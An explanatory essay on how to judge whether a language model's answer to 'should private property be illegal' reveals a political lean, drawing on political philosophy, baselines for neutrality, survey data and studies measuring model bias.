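# Does a model's answer on whether private property should be illegal reveal an ideological lean?

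## What the question asks and what counts as a lean

A language model is politically biased if its answers tend to favour one political side. Language models are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to answer people's questions. Researchers mostly test for political bias by asking a model political questions, such as whether private property should be illegal, and classifying its answers. A model will typically answer no to this question, and it may also praise private property for bringing freedom and prosperity. An assessor must then decide whether the answer favours a party, expresses a wider outlook such as support for a market economy, or only repeats what nearly everybody thinks.

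Here is an invented answer of the usual kind:

> No, private property should not be illegal. Owning things gives people some independence from the state and from one another, and it encourages them to work and invest, which is why societies that protect private property tend to be freer and more prosperous.

The first sentence gives a yes-or-no verdict on the policy. The second praises private property, which nobody needs to do to reject abolition. Somebody might oppose a ban because the police could never enforce it, or because pensioners would lose their homes, and still think that private ownership has done considerable harm. John Stuart Mill came fairly close to this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), Mill wanted a fair comparison between communism at its best and private property as it could be, and thought that the actual laws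 of property had never yet conformed to the principles behind them.

Praising private property also involves claims beyond the verdict that it should be legal: that ownership makes people independent, that it gets them to work and invest, and that these effects explain why some societies are freer and richer than others. Someone who would never vote to abolish private property could dispute any of these claims.

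### Which property, and what kind of ban

The answer depends on what "private property" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a private property system as one that assigns particular things, such as pieces of land, to particular individuals, families or firms, who may use them as they please and exclude others, including those who need them more. The usual alternatives are common property, where the rules keep a resource such as a park open to all, and collective property, where the community as a whole decides how to use a resource, through anything from a debate among village elders to a Soviet five-year plan. Every modern society mixes the three: streets are common, artillery is collective and toothbrushes are private. A familiar argument for private property is that people need rules about who may use what to avoid constant conflict. But common and collective property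 also provide such rules, so this need alone doesn't justify private property.

The kind of thing owned matters as much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism*, capitalists and socialists disagree about productive property, such as shops, factories and raw materials, not about personal property, the belongings people keep for their own use. The question is political when "private property" means legally protected ownership by individuals or firms, including of land and businesses.

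Homes are hard to classify as either personal or private property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists houses as personal property, along with toothbrushes and clothing, but a house stands on land, which is often the first thing opponents of private property want to take out of private hands. A rented house is even harder to classify, because it is an article of everyday use for the tenant and a source of income for the owner.

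"Illegal" could mean a ban, under which owning a factory becomes an offence. It could mean expropriation, where the state takes over existing holdings, with or without compensation, and perhaps leaves people free to build up new ones. Or it could mean only that the law stops protecting owners. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jennifer owns a steel factory and wants to close it, and the employees occupy it to keep it running. Under current law, Jennifer can call the police, who will evict them at public expense. If the law withdrew that protection, Jennifer could still call the factory hers without being prosecuted, but the police would not remove the employees.

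Partial restrictions also leave no obvious point at which private property becomes illegal. Many theorists treat ownership as a bundle: a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession, a power to let others in and a power to transfer the whole title to someone else. A legislature can remove one element and leave the rest. The owner of a building in a historic district may not be allowed to replace it with a skyscraper, yet most people would still call the building private property. With enough such restrictions, they would start to call the owner a steward.

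A socialist might want the steelworks and railways publicly owned but want people to keep their own clothes and kitchen tables. This person would answer no if the question covers everything that individuals own, but may well answer yes if it covers only the means of production (the land, buildings, machinery and materials with which a society makes things). They could also answer no on the second reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* defines a socialist society as one that puts the *bulk* of the means of production under social, democratic control, which leaves room for a privately owned bakery. The entry also separates socialism from statism, in which a state runs the economy without being answerable to the people who work in it, so a socialist could oppose an expropriation that merely handed the firms to officials.

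So a socialist could also answer with a bare no unless the question specifies what the law would forbid. "Should the law forbid individuals and companies to own land and businesses?" would be a better question, though a clumsier one. It is hard to tell which kind of property the invented answer is about, because "owning things" suggests personal belongings and "invest" suggests businesses.

### What opponents of private property argued

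In *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), Marx and Engels summed up communist theory as the "Abolition of private property". By this they meant "bourgeois" property, the capital held by a class that profits from other people's wage labour. They did not intend to abolish the personal income that workers need to live. They argued that capital is a collective product, since only the joint action of many people sets it in motion, and that whoever controls it therefore holds a social power over workers. Communism would remove only that power. To the objection that this would destroy freedom, they replied that freedom under existing conditions meant freedom to buy and sell, and that nine-tenths of the population had no such property to lose. To the objection that everyone would stop working, they replied that existing society should then have perished of idleness long ago, because its workers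 acquired nothing and the people who did acquire something did not work.

Marx and Engels proposed a gradual programme of ten measures for the most advanced countries. It included ending property in land, abolishing inheritance, confiscating the property of emigrants and rebels, and expanding state-owned factories. It also included a heavy progressive income tax and free public schooling, which many countries with market economies have since adopted in some form. A person could easily support some of these measures and reject others.

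Eight years earlier, in *What is Property?* (1840), Proudhon had answered "robbery". He drew a legal distinction between property and possession. He defined property as an absolute right over a thing, which lets an owner leave crops to rot. Possession is a matter of fact, so tenants and farmers possess what they use, while the landlord is the proprietor. Proudhon borrowed Cicero's example of a public theatre, where a spectator occupies a seat without owning it and has no claim to two more elsewhere in the house. The French Declaration of Rights had listed property with liberty, equality and security as natural rights. Proudhon objected that the other three hold for everyone alike, whereas most citizens never get to exercise their right to property.

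Proudhon's remedy was to "Suppress property while maintaining possession". He also rejected communism, as tyrannical and unjust, and used the name "liberty" for the form of society that should replace both property and communism. Praise of liberty is therefore an argument against Proudhon only if it comes with the claim that private property secures liberty.

### What its defenders argued

Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) starts from the premise that God gave the earth to mankind in common, so it has to explain how one person can come to own part of it without everyone else's consent. Locke argued that each person owns his own person and labour, and that whoever mixes his labour with something unowned, by gathering acorns or tilling a field, makes it his. He must leave "enough, and as good" for others and take no more than he can use before it spoils. Locke also argued that enclosing land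 benefits others, because cultivated land yields at least ten times as much as waste land. A person who lives off ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred wild ones therefore in effect gives ninety acres to mankind.

The productivity argument has held up better than the labour-mixing one. The idea that work leaves something of the worker in the object is hard to make precise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the phrase as rhetoric that supports other arguments. Locke's limits on property also count against some owners. He thought that the invention of money, and people's tacit consent to its use, had made larger possessions legitimate, so a reader who doubts that consent will find his defence much narrower.

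In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that property comes from convention, not nature. External goods can pass from one person to another without losing their value, there are too few of them to satisfy everyone, and people are generous mainly to family and friends. Together these facts make possession insecure and society hard to sustain. People solve this problem by leaving each other's goods alone on the condition that others do the same, much as two people can row a boat together without exchanging promises. Hume thought people would have no need to distinguish mine from yours if goods were as plentiful as air, or if everyone cared about strangers as much as themselves.

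This is a strong case for stable possession of some kind, but it doesn't settle who should own what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel have used Hume's view that property is a convention to defend redistributive taxation against Robert Nozick.

Nozick's defence of private property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) rests on rights and does not depend on any claim about prosperity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick held that individuals have rights which forbid sacrificing one person for the benefit of others, however large the benefit. Whether a holding is just depends on its history. The owner must have acquired it justly, received it by a just transfer, or got it back in rectification of an earlier wrong. Nozick's well-known example starts from any distribution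 of income the reader thinks fair. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the original distribution is gone, and to restore it the state would have to keep undoing people's free choices. Nozick concluded that only a minimal state, one that protects life, liberty, property and contract, is legitimate. His theory is incomplete at its foundation because he never specified which acts of first acquisition create a title.

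All three would reject making private property illegal, but they disagree beyond that. Nozick's argument implies that redistributive taxes, which mainstream parties dispute at every election, are wrong, while Hume's does not. Someone who accepts either argument could write a sentence praising freedom.

Socialists dispute the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on socialism sets out the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that property rights restrict freedom as well as protect it, because workers who tried to use a capitalist's machines without permission would meet with force. Every economic system leaves people free to do some things and not others, so systems have to be compared by how much they interfere and in what ways, and the result is far from obvious. The praise in the invented answer commits it to a view on that comparison, which it didn't need in order to reject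 abolition.

### Left, right and three readings of the answer

Political scientists have a working definition of the economic left and right. The *Belgium Questionnaire 2014* (2014), part of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, places parties on the economic left if they want government to play an active role in the economy, and on the economic right if they want a smaller role for it, with privatization, lower taxes and less regulation. The survey's 2019 round covered 277 parties in 32 countries and involved 421 experts, according to the *Codebook 2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* by Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues (2020). Surveys of this type treat ownership as a matter of degree. For six Latin American countries, the *Questionnaire Expert Survey* uses a twenty-point scale that runs from maximum state ownership of business and industry, such as oil and telecommunications, to opposition to all state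 ownership. Even the leftmost point on this scale concerns industry, not homes or farmland.

The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio distinguished left from right by their attitudes to equality, as Anderson explains in *A Sense of the Left*. Cremaschi's *On the Very Idea of a Left* traces the proposal to a short book from 1994. Bobbio's definition and the survey definition usually classify parties the same way, but they can give different results. Proudhon wanted equal wages and regarded all government of man by man as oppression, so he is on the left by Bobbio's definition but doesn't fit sensibly on a scale of government activity. The survey definition is easier to apply to a question about ownership and law, provided the assessor remembers that it leaves out people like Proudhon.

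The invented answer, which praises private property, can be read in three ways. It may show a partisan lean, meaning one towards one of the main competing parties or camps in a given country. If so, the model's other answers should also match the economic right's positions, for instance on tax rates or the sale of state companies.

The answer may instead show an ideological commitment, the acceptance of a broader outlook that rival parties can share. Parties that disagree about whether to raise or lower taxes may both want most businesses to stay privately owned. On this reading, the answer sides against Marx and Engels and against Proudhon without favoring either party.

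The answer may instead only report a shared view, as answering no to legalising murder would. The wording is only weak evidence either way. "Most people think" would suggest a report, whereas the invented answer asserts its claims outright, but people often assert common opinions outright too.

The second and third readings are the hardest to tell apart because a whole society can share an ideology. Marx and Engels believed that the ruling ideas of every age are the ideas of its ruling class. Anyone who agrees with them will see near-universal approval of private property as evidence of how far one outlook has spread, while someone who disagrees will see it as ordinary good sense. They are using different baselines, a baseline being the point or rule that an assessor treats as neutral, and the choice of baseline is open to argument.

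A lean is a consistent tendency of a model's answers to favour one side, measured from a stated baseline. A single answer may be a fluke of wording or chance, and one can calculate how much it can reveal. A model's "position" is likewise a tendency in its output. If an assessor asks the property question a hundred times in several wordings, and 97 answers reject abolition and 60 of those also praise private property, those proportions are the model's position on the question. The assessor can report them without settling whether the model has any belief behind them, much as the experts in the Chapel Hill survey can place a party on the economic left without settling whether a party has a mind.

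## Choosing the baseline from which a lean is measured

The property question has at least seven plausible baselines, and the invented answer is neutral by some and slanted by others.

### Parties and voters

One option is the midpoint between the parties. Suppose experts place a country's two parties at 8 and 14 on the Latin American survey's twenty-point scale of state ownership, where a higher number means more opposition to state ownership. The midpoint is 11, so a model at 13 leans two points to the right. If a third party then enters parliament at 2, the midpoint of the range drops to 8, and the same model leans five points to the right even though its answers haven't changed. Weighting the parties by vote share would reduce the effect of a small new party, but the baseline would then move at every election.

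Both original parties want private property to stay legal, and so would anyone halfway between them, so the verdict is neutral. The praise is harder to place, but it falls to the right of the midpoint if the party at 14 talks about private ownership much as the model does and the party at 8 would add a few sentences about its harms. A midpoint also isn't necessarily correct. If one party thinks a vaccine works and the other thinks it doesn't, saying that it half works is no more neutral than either view.

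The assessor could instead count an answer as neutral if it matches what most people think. This requires polling a representative sample on each claim in the answer separately. Most people in any country with a market economy would almost certainly reject abolition, at least if the question covered homes and belongings. It is less certain that most would endorse each part of the answer's praise of private property.

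Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on proposed rules for a model or add their own (Anthropic, 2023). They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Anthropic drew up 75 principles from the results. Most statements had broad support, although the voting software also identified two groups with different opinions. Each person cast only 34 votes on average, so the support for any one statement came from far fewer than 1,000 people.

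A majority baseline works badly where opinion is close. If 52% of voters want a higher inheritance tax, a model that supports the increase counts as neutral and one that opposes it counts as biased, and a small shift in the polls would reverse those labels. The result also depends on whose majority counts, because people in many countries use the same model. Majorities have also held views that few people would now want a model to treat as neutral. In the 1950s, for example, most Americans disapproved of marriages between black and white people.

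A stricter rule counts a claim as neutral only if every main party accepts it. The assessor would set a threshold, such as 5% of seats, and check the manifestos and votes of every party above it. In most democracies, the answer that private property should be legal counts as neutral under this rule. The claim that private ownership makes people free probably fails wherever a socialist party has enough seats, because that party may well dispute it.

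The result depends heavily on the threshold. A small communist party is excluded at 5% but counted at 1%, where its opposition to private ownership of industry may be enough to make the model's "no" a partisan answer. The rule is also little help on questions where large shares of the main parties take opposite sides, because it classes every answer as partisan. In a one-party state, it would class the ruling party's programme as neutral. One can also object that whatever the parties agree on is itself a political position.

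### Laws and experts

Article 17 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to own property, alone or with others, and forbids arbitrary confiscation. An assessor who uses rights documents and constitutions as the baseline would therefore count the verdict that private property should be legal as neutral. Praising property for making countries rich goes further than the article, which only protects ownership. Article 17 also doesn't specify what people may own, so a government could argue that it complies while keeping all heavy industry in public hands. The two human-rights covenants of 1966, which turned much of the Declaration into binding treaties, omit the general right to property.

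National law is a worse baseline than the Declaration because parties argue about what the law should be. If current law always counted as neutral, anyone who wanted to change it would count as biased. Rights documents change more slowly. People still had to choose which rights to include, but the documents give the assessor a fixed list to check an answer against. Shany (2026) raised this point in *In Claude We Trust?* about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, asking what is lost when such a document does not name rights explicitly.

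Expert opinion is a better baseline for some parts of the invented answer than for others. An assessor could survey economists on whether secure ownership encourages people to invest, and treat the claim as neutral if, say, 80% agree. But economists can't measure whether a society is "freer" without first deciding what freedom is, and G. A. Cohen's objection that property rights also restrict freedom is about that definition. A survey of experts also can't settle whether something should be illegal, since that depends partly on values.

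The baseline also depends on which experts are asked. Economists and sociologists might give quite different answers, and either profession may have its own political lean. The Chapel Hill survey mostly avoids this problem because it asks experts where parties stand, not which party is right.

### How the model handles requests

An assessor can also measure a lean without taking a view on property, by checking whether the model treats opposing requests equally. The assessor sends two requests that differ only in political direction and compares the answers for length, quality, hedging and refusals, as Anthropic does with paired prompts. This baseline therefore requires at least two answers. The assessor could pair the property question with an equally extreme one from the other political direction, such as whether all public ownership should be illegal. If the model answers no to both, and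 praises public parks and schools as warmly as private property, its answer is neutral. If it praises only private property, it leans right.

It is hard to find a fair pair of questions, even when the two proposals look symmetrical. Several governments have tried something close to abolishing private ownership of industry, but hardly any have tried abolishing public ownership, so accurate answers about the two might report different things. A model that praised every institution would also pass a paired test.

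The last baseline is withholding a view. A model meets it by declining to answer or listing what different people think, and the assessor counts how often the model takes a side. On this baseline, even a bare "no" is slanted. That seems too strict, since a model would also have to stay neutral on whether murder should be legal. Withholding can also influence readers, because if a model usually answers directly but declines this question, many people will infer that abolishing private property is a more serious option than they had thought.

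The table applies these baselines to a country where all the main parties reject abolishing private property, but one criticizes private ownership of industry.

| Baseline | A bare "no" | "No" with praise for freedom and prosperity |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the parties | Neutral | Probably leans right |
| Majority view | Neutral | Neutral if most people agree with each claim |
| What all main parties accept | Neutral | Leans right, because one party disputes the praise |
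| Law and rights documents | Neutral | Goes beyond what the documents support |
| Expert opinion | Outside what experts alone can settle | Neutral on investment if economists agree; undecided on freedom |
| Equal treatment of opposing requests | Neutral if the mirror question also gets a bare "no" | Neutral only if public ownership gets similar praise |
| Withholding a view | Slanted | Slanted |

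The verdict is neutral on most of these baselines but the praise is not, so an assessor who scores them together will lose most of the information in the answer. Several cells could be different in another country. For example, if a large party there wanted to nationalise all land, even the bare "no" would side with that party's opponents.

### Why full neutrality may be impossible

Every baseline fails somewhere, and *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no better one exists. It defines political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and gives theoretical and technical reasons why no model can fully achieve it.

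They argue on theoretical grounds that no position is politically neutral. A moderate view between left and right is still a political view. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. Doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. It is also unclear how anyone would confirm that a model was neutral, because its effects on users are hard to predict and nobody can fully know what its developers intended.

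The technical argument is that developers train models on text and human ratings that contain biases, and that models produce their answers partly by chance. Even a model that is neutral on average could sometimes give a slanted answer.

An assessor can still measure a lean from an openly stated baseline, even though the theoretical argument rules out one that everyone must accept. The point about inaction is weaker for the property question than for a close election, because a model that declined to discuss abolition would hardly affect the balance between its supporters and opponents. The technical argument shows that bias is hard to remove but doesn't prove that removing it is impossible.

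Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

Four of these apply to a single answer. A model can refuse to respond. It can avoid the question by giving related information, though even this may favour a side. For example, if a model is asked what share of the budget should go to schools and states only the current share, it may seem to endorse that share. A model can also present all reasonable viewpoints, which Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism, after John Rawls. Or it can take a side and identify it, which they call output transparency. For the property question, the model could do this by adding to the invented answer something like "this is how a supporter of market economies sees it".

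Three more approaches apply to a model's behaviour across many answers. Under uniform neutrality, the model gives much the same answer whoever is asking and whichever side the topic favours. Fisher and colleagues write this as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the model, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of facts about the user or the topic. This is close to the equal-treatment baseline. Under reflective neutrality, the model mirrors each user's politics, so a socialist and a libertarian would get different answers about private property. The third approach is for the developer to publish the model's known biases. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", with separate versions for different countries and languages because a model's lean may vary between them.

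The last approximation applies to all the models in use, taken together. If different models have different leans, people can compare them or choose one they like, much as they do with newspapers. On this view, a model that praises private property is no problem as long as another model criticises it and users know about both. Fisher and colleagues thought this condition did not yet hold, because most models had a liberal bias, in the American sense of the word.

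Each approximation has drawbacks. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide what is reasonable, and it can make a fringe view look as credible as a well-supported one. Mirroring users may reinforce what they already believe. Labelling a bias does not stop it from influencing people.

Fisher and colleagues offer a decision tree for choosing between the approximations. Under it, when a question asks for an opinion without forcing a viewpoint, the model should give a balanced overview if the topic has several commonly debated perspectives and such an overview is feasible. If the topic has little or no debate, as in their example "Should we have slavery?", the model can answer directly.

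The property question could fall under either branch of the tree, depending on the kind of property it covers. If it covers only personal belongings, it resembles the slavery question and a direct "no" is fine, but if it covers land and factories, an assessor might want an overview. The tree doesn't specify how many people must disagree, or where, before a perspective counts as commonly debated.

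Fisher and colleagues then tested which approximations models used. They assembled sets of American-focused questions and decided in advance how models should respond to each set. The sets included 44 practical questions about voting, 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration, 30 highly harmful requests and 150 political opinion questions, 40 of them from the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. They presented the opinion questions in 20 formats. GPT-4o classified each response as using one of the four single-answer techniques, answering directly without bias, or showing bias.

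On political opinions, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in 20.8% of its answers. The rights questions are more relevant here because Fisher and colleagues thought models should answer them directly, and a statement based on Article 17 would be one of them. GPT-4o answered these questions directly 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only 8.3% of the time, giving several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoiding the question in 16.7%. Llama 3.3 gave biased answers in 20.8% of cases. So models that treated ordinary political questions similarly differed a lot on questions the researchers considered settled.

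These figures are rough. Two people checked 15 answers from each set, and on the rights questions they agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 60% and 40% of the time, compared with 89% and 78% on political opinions. GPT-4o also labelled its own answers, which makes its good results a little less impressive. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Perhaps the more lasting result is that even with written categories, people and models often disagree on whether an answer about basic rights is direct, balanced or biased.

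### A party baseline built from parliamentary votes

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compared models with real parties by having the models vote on the same motions. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch Second Chamber with the votes of 15 parties, 10,584 from the Norwegian parliament with the votes of 9, and 2,480 from the Spanish Congress with the votes of 10. Using every motion from a given period avoids a weakness of quizzes with a few dozen statements, which is that researchers have to pick the questions. Chen and colleagues also removed the motions' preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the part that proposes an action.

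Chen and colleagues tested eight general models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama and Mistral, plus one specialised model each for Norwegian and Spanish. The models had to reply only "for" or "against", with "abstain" as a third option in Spain. This forced-choice format measures a model's verdicts but not any praise it might give.

To place the models on a left-right scale, Chen and colleagues used the scores that Chapel Hill experts had given the parties. They applied partial least squares regression, a statistical method that finds the combinations of votes which best track those scores. In its simplest form, with a single score per party, the method first gives motion *j* a weight proportional to

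Σₚ (xₚⱼ − x̄ⱼ)(yₚ − ȳ),

where xₚⱼ is party *p*'s vote on the motion (1 for, −1 against), yₚ is the party's expert score, and x̄ⱼ and ȳ are the averages across parties. A motion that right-wing parties support and left-wing parties oppose gets a large positive weight. Chen and colleagues then fed each model's votes into the fitted equation to predict the score that experts would give a party voting the same way. They checked the method by leaving out one party at a time and predicting its scores from its votes, which recovered between 81% and 97% of the variation.

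If every party voted against a motion to make private property illegal, xₚⱼ would equal x̄ⱼ for every party, every term in the formula's sum would be zero, and the motion would have no weight. A model's vote on it would therefore not change the model's position on the scale. This kind of party baseline measures where a model stands on questions that divide parties, and the property question usually isn't one of them.

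Most of the models were on the centre-left. In the Netherlands, their economic scores were roughly 4 to 6, the same range in which Chen and colleagues place the social-liberal D66 and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. In Norway they were somewhat further left, close to Labour and the Socialist Left. In Spain they were between the moderate left and the centre, closest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties. Chen and colleagues also found that the models voted most often with left-wing and green parties, and least often with right-wing ones such as the PVV in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain.

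The size of this lean also depends on the baseline. The Chapel Hill scale runs from 0 to 10, so the models' Dutch scores of 4 to 6 straddle its midpoint. An assessor who measured from that midpoint would call the models centrist, while one who looked at which parties they voted with would call them left-wing. On the survey's cultural scale, which runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist, the Dutch scores were around 5 to 6. That is far from the progressive parties' 1 to 2 and fits poorly with the paper's overall description of the models as culturally liberal.

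No level of agreement is obviously neutral, either. Parties vote differently, so no model can agree fully with all of them, and even one that always voted with the chamber's majority would agree with some parties more than others. A tendency to say "for" could also distort the results, because a model with that tendency would look close to whichever parties support the most motions, whatever the motions were about.

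Another of their experiments avoids some of these problems by using the model's own votes as the baseline. Chen and colleagues repeated each motion, attributing it to a different party each time, and measured how the model's support changed. If a model supported 600 of 1,000 motions with no party named and 540 of the same motions when told that they came from Vox, its score for Vox would be −6%. Most models became less supportive when a motion supposedly came from a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. Ideology did not explain the whole effect, though, because Mistral's model became less supportive of motions attributed to nearly every Norwegian party, and the Norwegian model became less supportive of those attributed to both the far-left Red Party and the centre-right Conservatives.

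This is good evidence of unequal treatment because the text of the motion stays the same. It isn't conclusive, since readers can also infer something about the purpose of a vaguely worded motion from the party's name. A model might reasonably read "review the asylum rules" differently depending on who proposed it.

Rewording the instructions changed some individual votes, mainly in the smaller models, but not the overall pattern in the Netherlands and Norway. The larger limitation is that the models were all small or old by the time the paper appeared, so their positions may not match those of models people use now.

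### What developers and the US government ask for

Developers' written rules show, at least roughly, which baselines they have chosen. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

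The revised OpenAI Model Spec kept objectivity as a strong default, according to 林 (2026) in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers may explicitly ask a model to take a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one they would like. This is roughly uniform neutrality, and it rules out mirroring a user's politics unprompted. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

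In live disputes, being objective clearly means describing the sides without picking one. On the property question, it could mean either setting out the case for and against abolition without choosing between them, or giving the best-supported answer, in which case a plain "no" may be fine. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it doesn't want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level, which offers some support for the first reading. But a company can decline to judge morality in general and still let its model reject proposals that almost nobody supports.

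OpenAI's position on human rights doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes human rights as paramount and sets red lines against using models for severe harms such as crimes against humanity. Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged in the new version. They restrict what people may do with a model, and they don't apply to answering a question about property law. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new worked examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. With the property question, it is hard to decide whether the answer is obvious.

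Anthropic's rules for Claude come closer to addressing extreme questions. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic wants Claude to be fair and to be seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. It should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

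The condition about consensus implies that Claude has less need to present several sides when nearly everyone agrees, so a direct "no" to the property question would be acceptable if opposition to abolition counts as a moral consensus. The passage does not specify whose agreement counts or how much is enough. An assessor who polled Americans about their homes would reach a different conclusion about what Claude should do than one who polled socialists about factories.

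Claude should also generally avoid *unsolicited* political opinions, as most professionals do with the public. Someone who asks whether private property should be illegal has requested a verdict, so the "no" doesn't break this rule. Whether the praise breaks it is less clear, because it could be seen as the reason for the verdict, which any good answer would include, or as an opinion about capitalism that nobody requested. "No, and almost no political party proposes it" would answer the question with less risk of breaking the rule.

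Askell and Carlsmith concede that their approach to ethics is not fully neutral between philosophical positions. Where neutrality isn't available, they aim for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can be reasonably comfortable with. This baseline is looser than the one based on what all main parties accept, because some people can be uncomfortable with a judgment that meets it. Most owners and tenants would be comfortable with a "no", but fewer would be comfortable with the claim that private property explains why some societies are freer than others.

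President Trump's executive order of July 2025 directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should write these principles into contracts and what documentation to request from vendors.

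The order's exception for judgments that users can readily find out about resembles the transparency that Fisher and colleagues propose. A developer could presumably instruct a model to praise private property if the developer published that instruction. But the order has no separate rule for extreme questions, and it doesn't define an ideological judgment. Support for private property could be one, since socialists reject it, or it could be too widely shared to count.

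The order also judges neutrality partly by what developers intended, which Fisher and colleagues think cannot be fully known. If a model praises private property because most of its training text did, nobody may have intended that, and the answer would comply. If a developer had trained the model to write the same sentence, it might not comply. An agency that received the invented answer couldn't tell from the wording which case applied, and would have to ask the developer how it trained the model.

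## Whether consensus can count as neutral

The simplest defence of the model's "no" is that nearly everybody agrees with it. Agreement varies by country and by which property the question covers. Critics argue that a view doesn't become neutral just because everyone shares it.

### How far people agree about ownership

Pollsters rarely ask whether private property should be illegal. The closest long-running question comes from the World Values Survey, which has run in dozens of countries since the early 1980s. Respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means private ownership of business should increase and 10 means government ownership should increase.

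The table groups the answers from six countries in the World Values Survey's seventh wave, which began in 2017. The American figures come from the survey's *Private vs state ownership of business (Q107)* (2024), and the others from its files on Vietnam, China, Czechia, the Netherlands and Russia.

| Country | More private (1–4) | Middle (5–6) | More government (7–10) | Furthest government answer (10) |
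|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 29% | 10% | 3% |
| Vietnam | 50% | 25% | 25% | 11% |
| China | 29% | 32% | 38% | 8% |
| Czechia | 27% | 40% | 31% | 5% |
| Netherlands | 21% | 39% | 19% | 3% |
| Russia | 16% | 30% | 44% | 15% |

About a fifth of the Dutch respondents gave no usable answer, so their row adds up to much less than 100%. The figures are raw counts of respondents, not estimates for each population, so small differences mean little.

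People in these countries disagree about how much business should be private. Only the American sample has a clear majority for more private ownership, and in Russia people who wanted more government ownership outnumbered those who wanted more private ownership by almost three to one. But the question was about which kind of ownership should increase, and countries start with different amounts of each. A Vietnamese respondent who chose 3 may still want more state-owned firms than a Dutch respondent who chose 7.

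The last column is the most useful for the property question. Anyone who wanted the state to take over all private firms would presumably choose 10, so that column gives a rough ceiling on support for a full takeover. The ceiling is 3% in the United States and 15% in Russia. Actual support is probably much lower, because someone who only wants the railways returned to public ownership could also choose 10. The scale has no place for an anarchist like Proudhon, who wanted neither private nor state ownership.

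Opinion has also shifted over time. According to VoxDash's *Private vs state ownership of business*, which pools all the countries in a wave, 41% of respondents in the early 1990s chose 1 to 4 and 34% chose 7 to 10. In the wave that ended around 2015, the shares were 32% and 38%. Different countries took part each time, which may explain some of the change.

An older question from the same survey comes closer to asking about abolition, because it asked who should own businesses. VoxDash's *How business and industry should be managed* gives the results from the early 1980s. About 42% thought that owners should run their businesses, and another 42% wanted employees to help choose the managers. Only 12% thought employees should own the business, and 4% thought the state should. So about five in six people wanted to keep private owners, though half of those wanted to limit the owners' control.

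These results support the model's verdict on whether private property should be illegal better than they support its praise of private property. None of the questions was about whether private property makes people free, and someone who wants the government to own more of industry may well doubt that private ownership is why some societies are richer. People who want more government ownership are a small group in the American sample but the largest group in the Russian one.

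### What governments have agreed on

Governments have found it easier to agree that people may own property than to agree on what they may own. According to Utrecht University's *Article 17*, the phrase "alone as well as in association with others" in the Universal Declaration was a compromise between countries that saw private property as the foundation of a free society and countries that saw it as the source of inequality and wanted the state to manage property for everyone. United Nations records of the 1948 debate include a request for wording general enough to cover every form of ownership, including cooperatives. *The Right to Property in Global Human Rights Law*, an essay from a libertarian publisher, adds that communist and Latin American countries whose constitutions protected only personal property supported an earlier draft.

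The compromise on the right to property failed when governments tried to turn the Declaration into binding treaties and had to decide what the right would require of them. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the Tenth Session* (1954) describes how this happened. The Commission had put off the question in 1951 and 1952. In 1954 its 18 members, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Poland and India, spent six meetings on a property article for the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. None of them opposed such an article in principle.

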